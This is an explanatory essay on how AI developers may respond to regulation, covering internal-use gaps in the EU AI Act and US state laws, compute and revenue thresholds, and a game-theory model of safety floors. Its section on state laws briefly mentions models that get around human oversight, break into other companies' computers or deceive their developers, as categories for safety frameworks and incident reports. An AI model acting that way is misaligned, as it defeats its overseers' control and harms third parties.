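Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several voluntary steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It had also delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

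The release pause reduces public misuse but does not restrict internal use. The 14-day wait restricts internal use for only one purpose. If a model stayed inside the company as long as GPT-4 did, the wait would cover less than a tenth of that time.

The training delay postpones every risk from the next model, but opinions differ on how much this achieves. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay but argues that it does not go far enough. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The two views are compatible, since a delay can hurt one company but barely slow the whole field, especially when smaller-scale research continues.

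### Is regulation the reason?

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the companies are holding models back to avoid release duties. The employees gave safety as their reason, and Amodei says that no incident prompted the training delay. Companies also have commercial reasons to hold models back, which they are less likely to mention. A large model may need too many scarce chips to serve the public at an attractive price. Keeping a model secret also stops competitors from studying it and can give its owner a lead in research.

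The release duties in American state law also seem to require too little work to explain much of why developers hold models back. Under New York's law, for instance, a developer must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. Developers can put all this in the technical document they normally publish with a new model. No company would give up a profitable product to avoid that. Mandatory approval before release would be a much stronger reason to wait. Developers may already fear something similar after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

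A developer that wanted to avoid one jurisdiction's release rule could sell its model everywhere else, as some companies did when they launched late in Europe. The models that Mills describes are not on sale anywhere, which fits concerns about safety, cost or competition better than an attempt to avoid a particular law. However, fear of the US government could also lead an American company to withhold a model worldwide.

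A developer can also limit a release to comply with regulation. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* notes that European guidance on serious risks recommends staged access and vetted users, and that Anthropic appeared to be doing this with Mythos. A study that counted every restricted release as avoidance would mistake such compliance for avoidance.

### The EU AI Act and its research exemption

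The EU AI Act does not explicitly mention internal use, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers such use. Much depends on whether the rules in question apply to a model or a system. A model is the trained network, while a system also includes the software, tools and permissions that let it do useful work. The Act covers a system once someone puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, it refers only to placing them on the market.

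Read literally, this rule leaves out a model that a developer never sells. Pistillo argues that the gap is narrower than it looks, because a model needs tools and permissions to be of much use inside a company, and adding them turns it into part of a system. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into the developer's own system and puts that system into service.

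But the same recital excludes a developer's own model from these duties if the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* therefore concludes that the Act generally does not apply to internal models.

Even on this reading, the Act could cover the internal models that matter most. If a developer's staff rely on an internal model to write most of the code for a commercial product, the model is hard to call inessential. Freshfields reports that the European Commission's guidelines also treat some models used for internal processes as placed on the market. Andrš warns companies not to assume that unreleased models fall outside the Act.

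A separate exemption covers models and systems built and deployed specifically for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A developer might argue that a model that designs training methods qualifies. But Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and under it other systems used for research remain subject to the Act.

Since the Act defines neither kind of research, Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law. There, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, whereas product-oriented research can run at full production scale. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the fault, but not a system that helps the company train its commercial models more efficiently.

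Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has limits. Some purely scientific projects, such as the particle collider at CERN, are enormous. EU data protection law interprets scientific research broadly and includes privately funded work and technological development. Purpose is also a poor guide when one project produces both a scientific paper and a better product. On balance, the word "sole" makes it difficult to exempt a general-purpose model that staff also use for ordinary engineering, but the question is still open.

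Location could matter as much as purpose. An American developer might keep an internal model away from its European staff and argue that it has not used the model in the EU. Pistillo suggests that sharing the model's output with staff in Europe could be enough to trigger the Act, so the developer would have to withhold the output too. If the developer has signed the Act's code of practice and later sells the model in Europe, the code calls for it to assess serious risks across the model's whole life, including development. The largest gap therefore concerns models that companies permanently keep internal and outside Europe.

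### What the American state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois all address internal use explicitly. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. California's SB 53 uses nearly the same definition, as Kwon and Casper show. The public report on a new model is due only when the model is deployed, but large developers have other duties that do not depend on release.

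| Law | Main duty at release | Duties for internal use | Outside check on internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Detailed model report | Disputed; a general safety framework and incident reports if the Act applies | Commission can request documents |
| California SB 53 | Public transparency report | Safety framework and confidential risk summaries | Protected whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Public transparency report | As in California, plus a filing before development in the state | No routine check |
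| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Public transparency report | Confidential risk summaries; safety framework from 2028 | Protected whistleblowers; annual audit from 2028 |

In all three states, the safety framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer normally sends the state a confidential summary of its risk assessments every three months. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 shows that lawmakers removed internal risk assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. This protects trade secrets but prevents outside researchers from checking the assessments.

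The laws' wording leaves gaps. A developer must review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but none of the laws defines the word. The developer also decides which changes to a model are large enough to require a new public report. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that staff assess in January and then retrain every day in February. By March it may have different abilities, even though no single change looked important.

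The duty to report incidents is also narrow. In New York and Illinois, developers must report the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control only if it results in death or injury. A model that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone would be reportable only if it caused catastrophic damage or deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

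Developers can also sell an internal model's output instead of access to the model. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to design a drug and sells the design. No third party has used the model, so the company has probably not deployed it under the state definitions. The EU's rule might still apply, because the model was essential for providing a product to others.

New York's law comes closest to imposing duties at the training stage. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without first filing a statement. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but does not list its models. A developer could also do this work outside New York.

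Illinois will have the strongest check. From 2028, an independent auditor must examine whether a large developer has complied with its framework and reporting duties, and the developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary. The auditor could therefore look at the evidence behind the confidential summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, but any such standard for audits would depend on Illinois's law alone.

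### Starting duties before release

The incentive to withhold a model depends on how much stricter the rules become at release. In the earlier example, release costs the developer $50 million. If $40 million of that pays for security and safety tests that the law already requires at first internal use, the developer can avoid only $10 million by keeping the model internal. Some difference will always remain, because filters against public misuse serve little purpose before release.

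A law could impose duties from the start of training, which is fairly easy to identify because a large training run uses a large number of chips for weeks or months. But nobody can test the finished model yet, so the law could reasonably require only notification and good security at that stage.

A model's first internal use is a better time for safety tests than its release, but it is much harder to define, because staff may begin with a few experiments and gradually come to rely on the model. Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on how a system is used, such as whether it does important work or has access to sensitive infrastructure. This rule would follow the risk closely, but the regulator would have to trust the company's description of that use. Alternatively, duties could begin once the company has used a certain amount of computing power to run the model. That is easier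 to verify, though a harmless system could reach the threshold before a dangerous one.

Early duties could also burden useful research. Developers train many experimental models they never intend to sell, some of them to study safety problems. If each one needed a full assessment, researchers would run fewer experiments, and small projects would be affected most because the cost of an assessment is fixed. An exemption for small, isolated experiments would help, but would give companies a reason to describe larger projects as experiments.

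Secrecy is a harder problem. A regulator can test a public model by opening an account, but it may not know that an internal model exists. Kwon and Casper describe how this would weaken a federal bill introduced in September 2025. The bill would let officials demand code, training data and model parameters, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Strict duties that begin when a company first uses a model internally could increase secrecy by encouraging the company to tell fewer employees about the model and write less down.

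Inspectors inside the company would make regulators less dependent on its own reports. Nuclear regulators already station inspectors at power plants, and American drug companies must submit trial plans before they test a new drug on people. Amodei proposes that legislation provide for embedded evaluators with access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. Such evaluators could see how staff use a model from day to day, which a quarterly summary cannot show. However, detailed reports on unreleased models would be valuable to thieves, so the government would need secure facilities and skilled staff to handle them.

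A reasonable compromise would be to require notification, security and broader incident reporting from the start of training, and full safety tests before a developer relies on a model for important work or for building its successor. The penalties would also have to suit internal use. Kwon and Casper mention blocking a company's public releases until it complies with its duties on internal use. That could work well against a company with products to sell, but it would put little pressure on one content to keep its best models to itself.

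## Thresholds and start dates

The heaviest duties in the state AI laws apply only to developers above a certain size, and the EU applies its strictest rules mainly to models trained with a great deal of computing power. Such thresholds spare small companies costs they could hardly afford, but they also give a company just below the threshold a reason to stay there. Start dates can similarly give companies a reason to release products early, because those products may escape a duty or get extra time to meet it.

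### Why firms gather below a line

Suppose a law costs every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue $10 million a year, and a developer keeps 20 cents of each additional dollar of revenue as profit. A developer that grows from $500 million to $510 million earns $2 million more in profit but spends $10 million on compliance, which leaves it $8 million worse off. It breaks even only when its revenue reaches $550 million. A developer that would otherwise have reached between $500 million and $550 million therefore makes more money by staying at $500 million.

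Economists therefore look for a cluster of firms just below a threshold and a gap just above it. When the compliance cost is fixed,

width of the gap = compliance cost ÷ profit on each extra dollar of revenue

A developer far above the threshold pays the same $10 million but has no reason to shrink. The threshold matters little to a company that is growing fast. If its revenue doubles every year, it grows from $500 million to $550 million in about 50 days, and staying below the threshold would cost it far more than complying. Companies that expected to level off near the threshold anyway have the strongest reason to stop below it.

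### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known example comes from French labour law, which required firms with 50 or more employees to set up a works council with a budget, create a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and send the government detailed monthly reports on their labour contracts, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined the tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50.

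In most countries the number of firms falls steadily with size, by about the same proportion each time size doubles. The French records showed more firms than this pattern predicts from around 46 to 49 employees, and fewer just above 49. Firms well above the threshold were also scarcer than expected from the number of small firms. A fixed cost alone could explain the first two departures but not the shortage of larger firms, because a firm that has already paid a fixed cost has no reason to hire fewer people. Garicano and colleagues concluded that the duties acted mainly as a cost per worker, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

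The rules reduced French GDP by an estimated 3.4%, or by 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Much of the difference comes from unemployment, because firms that cannot cut wages employ fewer people. The distortion is visible in the firms with 49 employees, but they account for only part of its cost. Small firms gained because the duties did not apply to them and lower demand for workers held wages down.

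Other researchers doubt that so many firms really stayed small. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, counted employees from social security records, which are harder to manipulate because payroll software generates them for each worker. In these records the peak at 49 disappeared. Many employers had apparently understated their size on their tax returns, for which there was no substantial penalty. Whether a firm had a works council or a profit-sharing scheme also depended on its declared size rather than the size the researchers calculated.

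Garicano and colleagues noticed that the jump was weaker in payroll data. They attribute this partly to how those records estimate full-time jobs, and report that their cost estimates hold up with either source. The enforcement evidence still suggests that misreporting explains much of the peak. If so, the clustering was largely evasion rather than avoidance, and the true economic cost was probably well below 3.4% of GDP. AI thresholds will also work badly if companies measure themselves and nobody checks.

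Clustering also does not always occur. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) cites research finding that American livestock farms shrank to stay under a size limit in federal rules. But research on the Clean Air Act, which exempts small plants, did not find that firms manipulated their size, though it did find that they moved to unregulated counties.

### Heavier cars

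A company can also change its product to fit a lighter rule. Yew and colleagues give the example of Chrysler, which designed a small 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck because passenger cars faced stricter environmental requirements.

Ito and Sallee measured this kind of redesign in Japan, where the required fuel economy fell in steps as a car's weight rose. Hypothetically, a 1,410-kilogram car might have to travel 16 kilometres per litre, while a 1,430-kilogram car would need to travel only 14. Adding 20 kilograms could then be much cheaper than improving the engine.

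In "The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation," Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found large clusters of Japanese car models just above the weights at which the fuel-economy requirement dropped. They estimate that manufacturers made 10% of Japanese cars heavier in response to the rule, by an average of 110 kilograms. The extra weight increased fuel consumption, which the rule was supposed to reduce, and made the cars more dangerous to other people in a crash. A rough calculation based on the additional deaths puts the loss at about $1 billion a year.

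The Japanese government took weight into account because a heavy car needs more expensive changes than a light one to reach the same fuel economy, so a single standard would have imposed very unequal costs. Ito and Sallee found that the weight-based rule partly evened out these costs and was more efficient than a single standard without compliance trading between manufacturers. A single standard with such trading would have been better still, because no manufacturer would have gained by adding weight.

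### Nvidia's chips for China

American export controls on AI chips have led to several rounds of redesign. In August 2022 the chip designer Nvidia expected about $400 million in quarterly sales from China, all of it at risk from the first controls, according to Fortune (2023). The company soon offered Chinese customers modified chips that stayed within the limits. A table in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) follows the sequence:

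| US action | Chips it covered | Chips Nvidia then designed for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100, H100 | A800, H800 |
| Autumn 2023 | A800, H800 | H20, L20, L2 |
| Spring 2025 | H20 | B30, B40 (in development) |

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded both a limit on processing power and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on the rate of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia cut that rate to 400 in the A800 and H800, so the rule did not cover them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek later used the H800 for one of its language models.

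In 2023 the government switched to measuring a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size. Nvidia's next chip, the H20, had fewer processing cores but fast memory, which suits it to running trained models. In each round Nvidia reduced some of what the government measured and kept as much as it could of everything else.

The redesigned chips were still weaker than the originals in at least one respect, so the controls had some effect. The size of that effect depends on whether the rules measured the feature that mattered. The government took about a year to extend the controls to the A800 and H800, and another year and a half to extend them to the H20. Chinese companies could buy the modified chips in the meantime.

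More recently, American limits have been only one of several constraints on Nvidia's sales to China. China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the H20 in July 2025 and effectively blacklisted the B40 that September. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* describes a new rule on the more powerful H200, which the US government issued on 13 January 2026. By November, Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China even though the US government allowed it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia may still continue its strategy of tailoring chips, since Liu's *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip* cites two employees who describe plans for small shipments of another chip made specially for Chinese customers.

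### The thresholds in current AI laws

The main AI thresholds are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

- **EU AI Act:** A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk, which brings the Act's stricter duties. The developer must notify the European Commission and can argue that its model does not carry such a risk.
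- **California, New York and Illinois:** A developer counts as a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. In California's law this total includes later fine-tuning and other major modifications. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Under the state laws, only developers above both the compute and revenue thresholds need safety frameworks and regular risk summaries. Those above the compute threshold alone have lighter duties, so a start-up could train one of the world's most powerful models and avoid the heavier duties because its revenue is still low.

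If one advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $14 million, and 10^26 operations cost roughly $140 million. Compliance costs of a few million dollars could therefore affect the plans of a developer near the EU's threshold. They would hardly matter to a developer spending a billion dollars on a model, which would have to make the model far smaller to fall below the threshold.

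### Why training compute is losing value as a measure

Training compute has practical advantages as a threshold. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and the companies operating the data centres may be able to verify it, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor commissioned before the state passed its law. A dangerous ability shows up only in tests of the finished model, which is too late to trigger a rule about security during training.

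The same amount of computing produces a more capable model every year. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance each year, then after three years a developer could match a model that once took 10^25 operations with 1.25 × 10^24, an eighth of the EU's threshold. Ordinary progress would make equally capable models fall outside the rule, even if developers did nothing to avoid it.

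DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, competed with leading American models. The company reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active at a time. The standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues list further problems. Models that handle text, images or sound need very different amounts of computing. Many newer models do more of their computing when they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. It is also unclear how to count the computing used to generate training data with another model. Training compute also doesn't measure how many people use a model or what they use it for.

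The largest developers keep using more computing power, so more of their models cross any fixed threshold. The threshold can therefore cover more models each year while missing more of the efficient models that would once have seemed dangerous. A higher threshold would exempt models that have become ordinary but miss even more of the efficient ones.

For these reasons, Bommasani and colleagues recommend against using training compute as the only criterion, and suggest it may work best as an easy first filter for models that need a closer look. They also advise against general measures of company size, such as staff numbers, because small companies can build influential models and large companies in other industries may only be experimenting with AI. The state laws partly follow this advice by applying their heavier duties only to companies with both a large training run and high revenue.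 But revenue is still a general measure of size, so a small company with a powerful model can avoid those duties.

### No evidence yet of clustering among AI models

No published study seems to show AI developers keeping models just below 10^25 or 10^26 operations, or revenue just below $500 million. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance of the EU's AI Act in mid-2025, though they cite other researchers who consider its compute thresholds easy to game. That argument is about incentives, and nobody appears to have confirmed it with data, although companies can generally find ways to stay under almost any numerical limit.

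A similar bulge in the training compute of AI models would also be hard to detect. The French study covered about 200,000 manufacturing firms each year, while few models come near the AI thresholds. Many developers do not publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Garicano and colleagues show that in the French model, a moderate error in measured size makes the bulge almost impossible to see. The error in their example is typically a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, and outside estimates of training compute may well be less accurate.

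Regulators could provide better data because they can ask developers for exact figures. But a developer that wrongly decides its model is below the threshold may never contact the regulator. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and few showed any sign of complying. Without independent records of computing use, a regulator could not easily tell whether a developer had planned a smaller model or miscounted.

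Anyone can compare the specifications Nvidia publishes for its chips with the government's public export limits, so the chips are the clearest case of products designed to fit an AI-related threshold. This case doesn't show whether model developers behave the same way, because complying with export controls meant losing a large market, while complying with current AI laws mostly means extra work.

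### Exempting products already in use

New rules often spare existing products because changing them is expensive and their owners bought them in good faith. The economist Howard Gruenspecht described a drawback of this exemption in *Differentiated Regulation* (1982), an article on emission standards for new American cars. Stricter standards raise the price of new cars, so people keep their old, dirtier cars longer. Total emissions can then rise for several years, even though every new car is cleaner than the one it replaces.

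Suppose a car needs an $1,800 repair and would be worth $1,500 afterward. The owner would normally scrap it. But if stricter standards make new cars more expensive, more people want used ones, and the repaired car may be worth $2,000, enough to justify the repair.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into compliance. In theory, this gives a developer a reason to keep selling an old model instead of replacing it with a new one that must comply immediately.

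The effect is probably small for leading models. Customers often abandon a language model within a year or two because a newer one is better or cheaper, whereas a car can last for twenty years. Keeping old models in service also uses chips that could run newer ones. And because the exemption has a fixed end, keeping an old model postpones compliance by two years at most. Testing this would require comparing how long developers kept older models available in the EU and elsewhere, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

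The second exemption, which could matter more, concerns high-risk systems, such as software that helps to select job applicants. A system already in use when the high-risk duties begin generally falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities and their suppliers have a final deadline in August 2030, but most private users have none. A company with an exempt recruitment tool might therefore put off a major improvement, even one that would make the tool fairer or safer, because it would bring the whole system under the Act. Business software can stay in use for a decade or more, so the conditions are closer to those for cars. Postponing the start of the duties also increases the number of exempt systems.

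### Acting before a rule begins

People can also respond to a rule before it applies to them. The US Endangered Species Act restricts logging on land where a protected species lives. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pine trees, so a landowner who lets pines mature risks losing the right to cut them, and has a reason to cut them before the birds arrive. Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael, in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), examined more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990. The closer a plot was to known woodpeckers, the more likely its owner was to cut the trees, and the younger the trees were when cut.

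Something similar may have happened with chips. The Congressional Research Service notes that the US government takes time to prepare new export controls, which can give Chinese companies enough warning to stockpile chips and chipmaking equipment. Under terms China set in 2020 when it approved one of Nvidia's acquisitions, Nvidia must let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors, which may have helped them stockpile. It is unclear how much stockpiling resulted.

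For AI models, the equivalent would be a rush of launches just before a start date. A model released in the EU on 1 August 2025 had two years to comply, while one released two days later had to comply immediately. Yet OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the start date. OpenAI apparently had little to gain from hurrying, and the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models for another year. One launch doesn't rule out a rush by others. Researchers could test for one by using GovAI's record of model releases to check whether European launches bunched in July 2025 compared with American ones.

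Acting before a rule takes effect is most worthwhile when the product stays useful for a long time. Timber can be sold and a stockpiled chip works for years, but a model released early may be out of date before its exemption ends. Open-weight models are an exception, because copies stay in circulation whatever a later rule requires of the developer. A law that announced strict conditions on publishing dangerous models a year before they took effect could therefore prompt developers to publish those models before the conditions applied.

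A short notice period reduces the risk that developers will rush out releases before the rules take effect, but it gives honest companies less time to prepare. A long period does little harm for routine duties such as documentation, because a developer gains little by rushing. For releases that nobody can undo, it would be better to apply a few basic safety conditions as soon as the law passes and add the rest later.

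### Making thresholds harder to avoid

The simplest way to reduce clustering is to introduce duties gradually. In the earlier example, a developer whose revenue crosses $500 million faces a $10 million cost. If the cost instead rose evenly from zero at $500 million to $10 million at $1 billion, each extra dollar of revenue would add two cents of compliance cost, and a developer that makes 20 cents on that dollar would keep growing.

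Many safety duties are hard to divide in this way, since half an audit may be worth little. Lawmakers can use several smaller steps instead. Five steps of $2 million each would leave five gaps of $10 million in revenue rather than one of $50 million, so no company would hold its revenue down very far. The state laws already have two steps. Ito and Sallee, who studied cars, caution that a smooth schedule removes the clusters but not the incentive. If requirements ease steadily as cars get larger, every manufacturer has a small reason to make its cars larger, and the response is harder to see.

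Using several criteria makes a rule harder to escape only if meeting any one of them is enough to be covered. If a rule applies only to companies above both of two limits, a company can escape it by staying below either one. The 2022 chip controls worked this way, so Nvidia could escape them by slowing the connection between chips. The heavier duties in the state AI laws also apply only to companies that exceed both limits. Extending them to companies that exceed either limit would cover start-ups with very large models, but also every large company with any AI model. The criterion used alongside high compute would therefore have to be more closely tied to risk than company size is, such as a poor result on a test for dangerous abilities.

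Lawmakers could also regulate companies rather than individual models. Once a developer qualified, perhaps based on its total spending on AI development, the duties would apply to all its important models, so it couldn't avoid them by shrinking one model to fit below a threshold. Counting affiliates together, as California does for revenue, prevents a group from escaping the duties by splitting into small companies. Regulating companies suits duties such as security and whistleblower protection, which concern the whole company. It is less likely to cover a small developer with one dangerous model, and it could burden a large developer's harmless projects unless the law exempted them.

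The European Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk even if it took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. It can consider the model's abilities, size, training data and number of users, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models that the threshold misses. A developer just below the threshold therefore cannot be sure of avoiding the duties, which weakens the incentive to stop there.

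Designation has drawbacks too. A developer may not know in advance whether it will be covered, and the regulator usually decides after training, too late to require better security during it. Designation also depends on the regulator noticing the model and acting quickly. The chip controls show how slow regulators can be, although designating one model should take less time than rewriting a rule for a whole industry.

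Designation and compute thresholds work best together because their weaknesses are different. A compute threshold gives early notice of the largest training runs, and designation can catch smaller models that prove dangerous in tests. The threshold needs regular review. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass another act to change them. A regulator with the power to adjust the threshold within limits could respond sooner, but it would need to give developers enough notice to plan their next training run.

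## Shifting safety work between model developers and application companies

Lawmakers have to choose which companies in a supply chain to regulate, as well as how large a company or model must be before a rule applies. Many AI products combine the work of an upstream developer, which builds a general-purpose model, and a downstream company, which adapts the model for a particular use and sells the result. If a law demands more safety work from one of them, the other may respond by doing less.

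In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (2026), the researcher Benjamin Laufer gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The upstream developer trains the language model and tests it for general faults. The software company checks that the product works in a clinic, arranges for people to review the summaries and monitors them for errors. If a law requires only the software company to meet a certain standard, the developer knows that the software company will have to make up for any work the developer leaves undone.

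### A game with two companies

*The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) analyses this response as a game. A regulator first announces a safety floor for each company, the minimum level of safety the product must have after that company's turn. A floor of zero means no rule. The upstream developer then invests in the model's performance and safety. The downstream company sees the result and can add to both, but cannot reduce either. Customers pay for the finished product, and the two companies split the revenue in a fixed proportion. Either company can stay out if it expects to lose money, and then neither earns anything.

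Revenue rises in proportion to the product's performance and safety, but costs rise faster. A company that adds x units of performance and y units of safety pays

cost = b × x² + c × y² + 2k × x × y

Because of the squares, doubling the work on safety quadruples its cost, as might happen when obvious faults are cheap to fix and obscure ones are expensive. The last term describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. Working on safety makes performance more expensive if k is positive and cheaper if k is negative.

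The main result does not depend on performance, so the example below leaves it out. Let u be the safety of the upstream developer's model and s the safety of the finished product. Then

upstream profit = q × r × s − c × u²

downstream profit = (1 − q) × r × s − d × (s − u)²

where q is the upstream developer's share of the revenue, r is what customers pay for each unit of safety, and c and d determine how expensive safety work is for each company.

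### How a low floor can reduce safety

Let r, c and d all equal 1, and let the companies split the revenue equally. With no rule, each company receives 0.5 in revenue for every unit of safety it adds. Its marginal cost is twice the amount it has already added, so it stops at 0.25, where marginal cost reaches 0.5. The product's safety is then 0.50, and each company's profit is 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

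Now suppose the regulator requires safety of 0.40 from the downstream company alone, which is less than the product's current 0.50. If the upstream developer invests nothing, the downstream company has to add all 0.40 itself or leave the market. It complies, because it then earns 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04 and would earn nothing by leaving. The upstream developer has no costs and collects 0.20, more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops investing and safety falls to 0.40.

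Without the floor, the same move would cost the upstream developer money, because the downstream company would still add only 0.25 and the upstream developer's half of the revenue would be 0.125. The floor makes free-riding profitable by forcing the downstream company to fill most of the gap.

By the same comparison, floors between 0.375 and 0.50 are harmful. An upstream developer that does nothing earns half the floor, which exceeds 0.1875 once the floor is above 0.375. A lower floor changes nothing, and a floor above 0.50 makes the product safer than it was. The damage is greatest just above 0.375, where the product loses a quarter of its safety.

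| Floor | Upstream adds | Downstream adds | Safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.40 downstream only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.60 downstream only | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.40 upstream only | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.2625 |
| 0.50 upstream, 1 downstream | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

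A stricter downstream rule raises safety, but the downstream company pays for nearly all of it. With a floor of 0.60, the upstream developer contributes just enough to keep its customer in business and takes all the profit. If the regulator applies the original floor of 0.40 to the upstream developer instead, safety rises to 0.65, because the downstream company still finds it worthwhile to add its usual 0.25. Laufer and colleagues find that regulating only the upstream developer never backfires.

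### Rules as a commitment device

The last row of the table is the most favourable case. With floors of 0.50 upstream and 1 downstream, safety doubles and both companies earn a third more than they did without regulation. Both can gain because each company normally pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half the revenue from it, so each does less than would be best for them jointly.

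The companies could promise each other to invest more, but neither could rely on the promise. If the upstream developer invests the agreed 0.50, the downstream company earns 0.25 by adding the same amount and 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. It would choose the second, leaving the upstream developer with 0.125. The upstream developer can foresee this, so it invests only 0.25. Economists call a floor that binds both companies a commitment device because it removes the temptation to break the promise.

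Renegotiating how the model developer and the application company split revenue doesn't solve the problem, because a larger share for one weakens the other's incentive. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 games in which the companies chose the split after learning about the rule, using three bargaining methods. Under each method, some safety floors still backfired and others still made both companies better off.

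The companies could reach the favourable outcome by themselves if a more detailed contract specified how much safety work each had to do and a court could enforce it. The case for regulation as a commitment device is therefore strongest where courts cannot easily tell whether a company has done the work. But a regulator must also be able to tell, so the floor helps only if public inspectors can check something a commercial partner cannot.

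Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, makes a related argument in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. He says that developers face pressure to skip safety steps when their competitors do, and that minimum standards can relieve that pressure. His argument is about companies that sell competing products, whereas in Laufer's game one company supplies the other. Both arguments explain why a company might welcome a rule that binds others as well as itself. But they are weaker when a competitor or supplier is outside the law's reach, because the law does not bind that company.

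### What the theorem proves

Laufer and colleagues prove that the harmful range is not peculiar to one set of numbers. In every game with quadratic costs where the market alone leads the companies to invest in both performance and safety, some floor slightly below the unregulated level of safety will backfire. A sufficient condition is that, for each company, k is smaller than √(b × c), b × r ÷ t and c × t ÷ r, where t is what customers pay for a unit of performance. In words, work on one attribute must not make the other so expensive that the company would rather specialise. (The published theorem places the harmful floor just below the upstream developer's own contribution. This appears to be a slip in the notation, since a floor just under 0.25 changes nothing in the example above.)

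A second theorem shows that if k is close enough to zero, whether positive or negative, floors slightly above what the companies would do anyway raise safety and both companies' profits. In the example, floors of 0.26 upstream and 0.52 downstream raise each company's profit from 0.1875 to about 0.192.

The theorems show that such floors exist, but not that a regulator is likely to choose one. In the simulations with bargaining, the harmful floors occupied a narrow range and reduced safety only modestly, while the mutually beneficial ones covered a wider range. The harmful range also depends on how the companies split revenue. If the upstream developer in the example keeps only 20% of the revenue, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.50. If it keeps 80%, the range widens to between about 0.30 and 0.50, because the developer gains more from work that the downstream company pays for.

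Several assumptions make free-riding easier in the game than it may be in practice. The game represents safety as a single number, so a downstream company can replace any missing upstream work with its own. In practice, a medical software company can add human review but may be unable to find a hidden fault in the model it bought. In the game, the downstream company also always complies if it stays in the market. If it might evade the rule, an upstream developer that cut its own safety work could end up with a less safe product and lower revenue. The theorems cover one company at each level, but Laufer and colleagues suggest that competition between upstream developers could reduce backfiring, because downstream companies would prefer suppliers that had already invested in safety.

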